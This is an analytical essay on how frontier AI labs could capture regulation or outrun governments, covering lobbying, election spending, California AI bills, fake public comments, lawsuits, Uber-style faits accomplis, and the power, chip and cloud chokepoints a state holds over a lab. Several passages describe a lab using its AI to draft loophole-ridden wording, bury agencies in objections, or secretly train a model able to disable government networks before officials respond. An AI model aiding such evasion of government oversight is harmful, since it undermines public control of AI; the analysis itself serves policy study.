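Frontier labs already employ lobbyists, fund election campaigns and sue over laws they dislike, as large companies in other industries do. Most of this is legal and much of it on the public record. A lab could make these methods more effective by using its AI and its private knowledge of that AI.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that an industry tends to acquire its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets people who already have a license keep competitors out. Scholars have associated the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

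Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. They define capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could refute. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that a rule suits a company, or that the company had a motive, is not enough.

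In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while gradually adopting the railroads' views. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what one interested observer predicted.

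When capture is weak, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Capture can also remove rules instead of adding them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One tool is preemption, where the national government overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks.

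A company can capture a regulator with money or with information. Campaign donations, the hope of a well-paid job and the fear of a well-funded opponent change what officials want, while information changes what they believe. Officials who know only what the industry tells them may sincerely pursue the public interest and still write the industry's preferred rule. Those who give in to money usually know what they are doing, so a company is more likely to outmaneuver a regulator with information.

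If a lab knew that new algorithms would let it train its next models with a tenth of the compute it uses today, it could mislead lawmakers by recommending a law that covers only models trained with at least today's amount. Officials who hadn't heard of the algorithms might agree, and the law would soon cover almost nothing. There is no evidence that a lab has done this, but Anthropic's 2026 models show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated.

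*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how companies might capture AI policy. Wei was a fellow at the research organization RAND. The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in nine. They identified donations and gifts in only four. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics.

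Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that regulation would be too weak or would never come. They spoke two years before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections, so they might rank money higher today.

### Lobbyists and former officials

The labs' spending on federal lobbying is growing fast from a low level. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. From July to September, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

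OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in those three months, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). These sums are small for these companies, but they exclude campaign donations, most advertising, and grants to universities and think tanks.

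People also move between the labs and the government. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. In the other direction, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and Michael Kratsios left Scale AI to become the White House's science and technology director in 2025.

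A government needs people who understand AI, and many of them have worked at labs. Having worked at a lab is not evidence that someone favored an employer. But one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected companies to eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. An official who expects this might treat the industry leniently even if no company has offered them anything.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

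Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks on opposite sides of the argument over regulation.

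Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favors stricter safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made two donations totaling $40 million to Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Public First Action as a nonprofit associated with the Public First network and says Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections.

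The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated an opponent without gaining an obvious ally, though other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law is risky.

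After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

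The AI networks copied their approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Molly White calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White attributes much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, but two years later the industry spent $64 million trying to keep him out of the Senate and failed, so lawmakers now have less reason to fear the PACs.

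Voters were even more hostile to the industry when they could vote on data centers directly. Stan reports that on November 3 they sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures were in ten states by CNBC's count, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The elections are good evidence that AI companies cannot simply buy public support. But a proposed data center is easy to see and affects voters' electricity bills. Few voters have an opinion on how a law should define a frontier model, so a company could weaken that definition without winning an election.

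Rivalry between labs gives officials some protection, because each lab can point out flaws in another's proposal. It helps much less when the labs' interests coincide. All the labs want to keep their algorithms secret, for example, so perhaps none will tell officials how much a disclosure rule leaves out.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and federal preemption

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it in August,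 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Most of the industry clearly wanted the veto and worked for it, but it is much harder to show that the veto went against the public interest. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection looks stronger now that labs can train frontier models with less compute. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, so we can't tell how much the companies contributed to the veto.

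Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The law relies on disclosure and omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability provisions for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European commitments instead. A critic could call SB 53 a case of weak capture, because it gives the public less than SB 1047 would have. A defender could reply that the experts Newsom convened after the veto recommended relying more on transparency.

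Many AI companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for this moratorium, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

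Preemption could be corrosive capture if Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place. Replacing them with a strong national law might serve the public better than keeping them. The Senate vote suggests that the industry could not openly get preemption without a replacement, even from a Congress whose majority generally favored deregulation.

### Is safety advocacy a form of capture?

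Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described, in which an established company welcomes rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Earle reports that some lawmakers suspect it of using safety concerns to freeze out rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public will get their expertise from dominant companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also attract pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine.

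The accusation of regulatory capture is plausible because a company with a large legal department can comply with new rules more easily than a start-up can. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to bear the same costs. But SB 53 doesn't fit this explanation well, because its revenue threshold puts the heaviest burdens on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. An economist interviewed by Wei's team also doubted that regulation would add much of a barrier to entry in an industry where a training run may cost a billion dollars.

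Supporters of regulation reply that companies have their own reasons to accuse others of capture. The title of the LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* refers to the tactic of alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that make such accusations when it suits them.

Both camps could profit from the policies they support. Anthropic would benefit if regulation slowed its competitors, and Leading the Future's donors would benefit if their companies faced few rules. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, neither motive proves capture. Internal documents would be much stronger evidence if they showed that Anthropic had exaggerated a danger to hurt rivals, or that an opponent of regulation had hidden a danger. Without such documents, it is quite possible that a company sincerely believes its warnings and also profits from them.

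### Finding bills and changing their wording

Lobbyists first have to find the bills that affect their clients. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (John Nay, 2023) tested whether an OpenAI model could tell if a bill in Congress was relevant to a given company, using information about both. The model was right about 75% of the time, barely better than the roughly 71% it would have scored by always answering "no", but an earlier OpenAI model had managed only 52%. For relevant bills, the newer model also drafted letters asking the sponsor for changes.

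Today's models are far more capable. They are useful for following the state legislatures, which considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and for checking amendments that appear shortly before a vote. They would make little difference to a lab that only followed Congress, where POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills, which a small staff could read.

A lab's AI could also help it draft its own amendments. If a bill's compute threshold counted only a model's initial training, a lab could stay under it by shifting more of the training to reinforcement learning. SB 53 prevents this by counting both, but a lab's AI could test thousands of other wordings against the company's confidential plans and look for one that seems innocent but exempts its next model. The legislature's lawyers could also use AI to look for loopholes, but without the plans they wouldn't know which ones mattered.

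Once the lab has settled on its wording, it could send each of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators a different letter, mentioning local employers and the legislator's past votes. Persuasion experiments suggest that such tailoring adds little to a good argument, so the lab would benefit mostly from being able to contact every legislator. Much lobbying also happens at private meetings and dinners, where a company still needs people whom officials trust.

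### Comments in bulk

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it before making it final. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of these comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

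In 2017, a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake public comments on net neutrality, or about 49 cents per comment (The Republic's *NY AG*). Another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from one 19-year-old student (Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*). The New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew that the contractors who produced the comments had committed fraud (Today's General Counsel's *AG Report*, 2021).

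The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, but its chairman had already supported repeal, so the fake comments may not have affected the decision. Language models would make a similar campaign cheaper and harder to detect, because they can word every comment differently.

A California case may be an example of this. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments (Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*). Government Technology reports that the comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica (2026). We can't tell from these denials how many comments were fake, and the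 board may have had other reasons for its vote.

Federal law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, but the number can still mislead journalists and politicians. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million within a day.

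A company could better influence the agency itself by submitting a few comments with new evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture agencies through information, but it could not cover what companies tell officials in private.

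### Suing to gain time

Comments can also support a later lawsuit. Agencies have to respond to significant objections, and a court can block a rule if they don't. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to answer one such objection adequately. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The researcher concluded that agencies discuss comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

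Suppose a lab's AI wrote 5,000 distinct technical objections to a proposed rule, and the agency's staff needed two hours to answer each one. Answering them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person. If the staff missed an important objection, the lab could sue over it. The agency could save time by using AI to group similar objections and dismiss trivial ones, but its lawyers would still have to check the answers.

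This tactic works only against agencies. Legislatures don't have to answer comments, so a company that wants to block a statute needs another legal argument, such as a constitutional one. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The law still took effect on January 1, 2026. A lawsuit delays a law only if a judge suspends it or officials choose to wait for the ruling.

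When a lawsuit does cause a delay, the company may benefit even if it eventually loses. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. If a court suspended an AI rule for a year before upholding it, the rule would take effect when models could handle tasks about ten times as long as when the agency wrote it.

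## Acting before the government can respond

A company that has won a year's delay can use it to change something that the government will later find too difficult to undo. Political scientists have studied such faits accomplis mostly in disputes over land. Dan Altman's 2017 article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* describes a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state takes at an adversary's expense, hoping that the adversary will give in rather than escalate. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, far more than the territorial gains states made by coercion.

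A state that wants another state's island can use a threat, a bargain or an accomplished fact. With a threat, it announces what it will do if it doesn't get the island, and the other side decides whether to give in. With a bargain, both sides agree to the change before it happens. With an accomplished fact, the state lands troops first, and the other side must then accept this or take on the burden of reversing it. A lab that says it will move abroad unless the government drops a rule is making a threat, and one that accepts inspections in return for a license has made a bargain. A lab that launches a product without a license, and waits to see whether officials dare to take it away from voters, is attempting an accomplished fact.

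The change can be physically reversible. The country that lost the island could perhaps retake it, but a war might do it more harm than losing the island. The seizing state therefore tries to take so little that the other side will accept the loss, but it sometimes misjudges. Altman's 2026 book on 175 attempted conquests traces many of the wars since 1945 to such miscalculations, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). In slides published by NSI (2018), Altman advises defenders to concentrate on deterring and reversing seizures. The best deterrent is often a tripwire, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whom the Soviet Union could not push aside without risking war with the United States.

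Governments can also act before companies can respond. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal Company, a move that War on the Rocks describes as a standard example of a fait accompli. Britain, France and Israel invaded a few months later but had to withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal.

### Operate first, change the law later

Most large American cities limited the number of taxis and required a license. Uber often started offering low-cost rides from ordinary drivers in their own cars anyway, and tried to get the law changed afterwards. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use that term for building a business around a plan to get the law changed.

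Barry and Pollman (2016, preprint) describe how a company can enter a market where its business is illegal or of doubtful legality, grow until it is "too big to ban", and then mobilize its users against any official who tries to ban it. Uber sometimes subsidized fares, which won it customers and support among voters. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave its drivers alone.

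In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride, and city hall received over 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. It imposed a cap in 2018, but by then the fleet was much larger.

Uber also hid from inspectors. In March 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to show some officials a fake version of the app, so they could not hail a ride and catch the driver.

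*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018) finds that Uber successfully disregarded American taxi rules that were still in force when it arrived. The political fight over new rules came later. Uber launched in San Francisco in June 2010. California's utilities regulator created a legal category for such companies in 2013, and in 2014 Colorado became the first state to pass a law authorizing them, according to Mobility Lab. Eventually 45 states passed substantial ride-hailing laws, and OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation* counts 42 that override local rules. *Who Governs What?*, a study of American ride-hailing regulation through 2018, finds that cities regulated the services soon after they arrived, while states overrode the cities when the companies lobbied them. AI companies that want Congress to override state AI laws are trying something similar at the federal level.

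Uber mostly did not outmaneuver governments, because officials knew what it was doing and many voters liked it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) even identifies opportunities for democratic feedback in this kind of lawbreaking. Greyball was an exception, because it kept inspectors from finding evidence they would have used.

### Where governments reversed it

Uber launched UberPop, its low-cost service, in Germany in April 2014. Taxi companies sued at once. Within days of UberPop's arrival in Hamburg in July, the city's transport authority ordered it to stop. A court banned it nationwide in September, and a ruling in March 2015 confirmed the ban. Thelen (2018) argues in *Regulating Uber* that this speed was decisive. Few drivers signed up, so passengers waited a long time and Uber never gained a large group of loyal users to mobilize. Germany's taxi companies also had national associations,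 which took the dispute to court before cities could start competing for the service. Sweden also barred UberPop but changed some taxi rules so that Uber could continue with licensed drivers.

Denmark took much longer. Uber arrived in 2014 and left in April 2017, citing a new taxi law that required fare meters and seat sensors. By then its app had about 300,000 downloads, and the company had about 2,000 active drivers in Copenhagen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing a proposal for tougher taxi standards, Uber withdraws from Denmark*. Drivers bore much of the harm from the reversal. Fortune (2017) reported that another 1,500 of them faced charges of operating taxis illegally.

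Uber has since returned to Denmark with a local partner that uses licensed taxis. An Uber executive told The Local that in 2017 the company had been "focused on confrontation and not cooperation". Uber (2025) announced on May 28, 2025, that it had bought Dantaxi, the country's largest taxi company. Fifteen months later the competition authorities made it agree to sell one of Dantaxi's two dispatch centers, along with the brand and the bookings made through Dantaxi's app. This was the first time they had intervened in a completed merger, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Uber is required to divest a significant part of Dantaxi* (2026).

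Success depends on the type of law and its penalties as well as on speed. Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to work best against state and local rules, where a company can start in friendly places and put pressure on the rest. National law applies everywhere, so a company can't choose where to start. Napster, a file-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing federal copyright cases. A company can treat fines as a cost of doing business, but the threat of prison for executives has made payment companies much more careful about operating without a license.

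### The response-time condition

Barry and Pollman quote the investor Yishan Wong on Airbnb, which helps people rent out their homes to travelers. Wong expected Airbnb to become a viable global business before its opponents could react and officials could debate, pass and enforce new rules. The same comparison applies to any accomplished fact. The state wins if

**N + D + A < E**

where N, D and A are the parts of its response time (noticing, deciding and acting), and E is the time the company needs to entrench the change. The change is entrenched once undoing it would cost more than the government is willing to pay. All four are in the same units, and E runs from the day the company starts.

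Suppose a lab launches an AI doctor without a license. Doctors complain immediately, so officials notice within a month. They need four months to decide what to do and one more to get a court order. The lab needs 18 months to sign up so many patients that a ban would overwhelm the clinics, so the government can stop it a year before that point.

Suppose a lab is secretly using its best model to build a better one, and would need 12 months at the ordinary pace of research to get a model that could disable the government's networks. Officials take three months to notice, about as long as Australia took to learn of the Medicare breach. They take two more months to decide what to do and another month to act. The table shows what happens if research runs at the ordinary pace and at three times that pace.

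| Time in months | AI doctor | Secret research, ordinary speed | Secret research, triple speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (N) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Decide (D) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Act (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total response time | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Entrench (E) | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Result | State wins by 12 | State wins by 6 | State loses by 2 |

In the last case, even if police could shut the lab down instantly, they would still arrive a month late. Unless the government decided or acted faster, it would have to notice the project in less than a month to stop it in time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company that speeds up its research could defeat a government that responds as quickly as before.

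The company can also slow the government's response. It can conceal what it is doing so that the government takes longer to notice, and it can lobby and sue so that the government takes longer to decide. The government can slow the company too, by ordering it to pause, which requires much less deliberation than a permanent ban. In Germany, early orders stopped Uber from growing while the case was still in court, so the final ruling could safely take until March 2015.

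Nobody knows E in advance. Officials who think they have a year may have four months, and the company may overestimate how much its users will do for it. E also depends on what is at stake, since a government would accept far greater losses to stop a private weapons program than to get rid of a taxi app.

### Five moves an AI company could make

A popular AI product resembles Uber most closely. It can add users quickly, they open it often, and the company knows a lot about them. Barry and Pollman look for these features in a politically useful customer base. The product can also spread faster than Uber did, because the company doesn't need to recruit drivers in every city. A government can undo mass adoption by ordering the company to withdraw the product. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians'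 data. OpenAI withdrew the service, made changes and restored it four weeks later. A ban now would be more disruptive, because people have built their work around these tools, and it would lose politicians votes. Both effects would be much smaller if a rival's product could do the same job.

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest move to undo. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had started giving them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not recover them all. A government could ban possession, order websites to take copies down and watch who rents enough chips to run a large model. It would have to keep doing this for years, and defend against whatever the model can do, until newer models made the released one obsolete. But a release gives rivals the same model, so a lab that wants to keep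 an exclusive lead has little reason to release its weights.

A lab could also build its AI into hospitals, banks or the electricity grid. Switching it off overnight might do more damage than leaving it running, so the government would probably have to replace it gradually. In July 2020, for example, the British government ordered phone companies to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Replacing an AI model could be quicker, because it is software and a rival's model may fit into the same system, but the operators would still need to test the new model and retrain their staff. In the meantime, the government could put an administrator in charge of the lab to keep the old model working, if enough of the lab's engineers agreed to stay.

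A new weapons or robot industry would take longer to entrench. Its factories need land, machinery and suppliers, and officials can see them going up. Early on, the government could seize the factories or block their supplies, though it would have to pay compensation and people would lose jobs. People can also go to prison for making weapons without permission, which would deter many executives. Civilian robots are legal and useful, so their maker could win political support from customers, as Uber did, and from towns that want the jobs. The government might then have to take control of the robots' software as well as the factories, since the company could otherwise keep sending the robots instructions. If the company already had weapons that could defend its factories, as in Cotra's scenario, many people could die if the government tried to seize them.

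The least disruptive move to undo is an internal model training its successor. Officials would first have to find out about the training, but they could then order the lab to stop, cut its power and have the new weights deleted. No customer would lose a service, though the country might lose ground to foreign labs. Officials could not delete what the lab's researchers had learned, or any copy of the weights that officials didn't know about.

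The government may not notice a company's internal project for months, whereas it notices a popular product immediately. But a popular product has users who will fight a ban, which an internal project lacks. A lab could get both advantages by developing a much better system in secret and then launching it everywhere at once. Officials would begin responding only at the launch, after the company had finished the slow work of development.

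### Whether operating in public makes a move reversible

With ordinary consumer products, a government generally loses little by missing its first chance to stop a company. The company needs app stores, banks and data centers every day to serve its customers, so the government can still stop it later. Denmark, for example, drove Uber out after the company had operated there for more than two years, and later broke up part of a completed merger.

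However, a government may never use its power to reverse what a company has done. American states could have banned Uber at any time, but nearly all legalized it. A late response also can't undo every loss. According to Thelen, the price of a New York taxi license fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to about $250,000 two years later. The city's 2018 cap on ride-hailing cars did not give license owners that money back.

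Some moves don't require the company to stay in business. A lab that had released its weights could go bankrupt, as Napster did, and the copies would still work. A lab that trains a successor in private needs chips and electricity but no customers, so officials have fewer chances to notice the training.

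## The physical and coercive leverage a state holds

The case for the state starts from the fact that even a secret training run needs a building, chips that somebody delivers and electricity that somebody supplies. Even an AI that could out-argue every official in Washington would stop running if a technician disconnected its power, and the technician wouldn't need to understand AI. A government can stop a lab by cutting off any one of the lab's essential inputs.

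### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thought superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons, and he did not believe the US government would leave such a technology to a start-up. He expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028.

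The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote *Anthropic and Alignment* for Stratechery in March 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. He starts from the claim that law ultimately depends on who can enforce it. Nuclear weapons, he argues, limit what even the United States can do to a country that has them. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that insists on deciding how others use its AI is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson concludes that such a company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. He did not think the models of the time were that powerful.

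Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, argued during the same dispute that elected leaders, not executives, should regulate the military. His claim is about who ought to have power, while Thompson's main claim is about who has it.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) replied that Thompson may be largely right about how powerful actors behave, but that this doesn't make their behavior acceptable. Wiblin also doubted that fear of a rival power explained the Pentagon's actions. A government with that fear would presumably have made rules for the whole industry rather than punish one company over a contract. If Wiblin is right, the dispute shows the government will use its leverage against a lab, but not that it would recognize a real rival in time.

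### Where one lab's computers are

Anthropic is a well-documented example because of its filing for a stock market listing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts the company's computing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, 5 GW in 2026 and over 15 GW in 2028. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) links between 5.9 and 9.6 GW of the contracted capacity to specific sites. The higher figure equals 18% of California's peak electricity demand.

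Other companies own most of this equipment. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it began renting from SpaceX in May 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic is also starting to set up its own data centers, but partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

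Google DeepMind's parent company owns data centers and designs its own chips, so it depends less on other companies for computing, but it is just as exposed to police action. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. There are also few very large sites to watch. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) uses Epoch AI's list of 96 of the largest, of which 76 are operating.

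The Chinese government controls its labs' inputs even more directly, because it owns the main electricity grid companies, the large telephone companies and the biggest banks.

The table gives rough estimates of how soon each kind of pressure would affect research inside an American lab once the government decided to use it.

| Chokepoint | Who can cut it off | When research would suffer |
|---|---|---|
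| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, police | Minutes, or days if the lab has backup fuel |
| New chips and spare parts | Commerce Department, chipmakers, Taiwan | Months to years |
| Data centers | Police and courts | Hours |
| Cloud landlords | The landlords, by choice or under orders | Hours under a court order, months under a contract |
| Network links | Telecom companies under orders | Slowly, if the research stays within one site |
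| Money | Courts, the Treasury, banks, investors | Days to weeks if accounts are frozen, years if only new investment stops |
| Export licenses | Commerce Department | Hours for foreign staff, perhaps never for Americans |
| Visas and clearances | Immigration and defense officials | Weeks to months |
| Executives | Prosecutors and judges | Hours to days, if their staff stop too |

### Electricity and buildings

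American authorities already order data centers off the grid in emergencies. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centers on the East Coast to use backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress (Inside Climate News, *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*).

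These powers exist to prevent blackouts and would not necessarily stop a lab. At an earlier stage of an emergency, the Texas Legislature's bill lets large customers run their own generators instead of using less power. To shut a lab down, officials would need a different legal basis, such as a court order, and would have to disconnect the generators too. The physical work is easy because backup generators typically have enough diesel on site for a day or two, and the police can stop deliveries.

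A sudden shutdown could harm other electricity users. In July 2024 about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at once, and operators had to reduce power plant output to keep the system stable. A government could avoid this risk by ordering the lab to power down over a few hours, although that would also give the lab time to copy its files.

Labs are becoming less dependent on the public grid. Better Data Center Project expects on-site gas to supply about 2.5 GW of Anthropic's capacity, roughly a quarter of the total it could trace to specific sites. Developers across the industry plan 177 GW of gas plants dedicated to data centers. These plants would protect a lab from a blackout or an overloaded utility, but they give it little protection from the state, because the government can order the pipeline company to shut off the gas. A site with its own solar panels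 and batteries would be harder to cut off from outside, but Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from such private power projects by 2032.

Police with a warrant could also occupy the building. The lab's customers would lose its service, and any other tenants might lose theirs. The lab could prepare by spreading its work over many sites and encrypting its weights, so that seized machines would be useless without the keys. But it would still lose the machines, which are hard to replace abroad. One cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

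### Chips and landlords

Refusing a lab new chips would do little immediate damage, because the lab could keep using its existing chips and few of them would fail each year. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Even if every faulty chip had needed replacing, Meta would have lost about 6% of its chips in a year at that rate.

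Being unable to grow would hurt the lab more. If Anthropic had to stay at 5 GW, it would have only a third of the capacity it plans for 2028, while its rivals kept expanding. Few bystanders would be hurt, because other companies would readily buy the chips. The lab could stockpile parts or use several kinds of chip, as Anthropic already does with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all four, and IDC (2026) points out that Anthropic's SpaceX agreement, its largest new source of capacity at the time, still relied on Nvidia.

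A company that rents out computing capacity can cut off an AI developer faster than a chipmaker can. Either side can end the original agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). The two companies' agreements will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and on the second in March, withdrawing all this capacity by the end of May, before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives.

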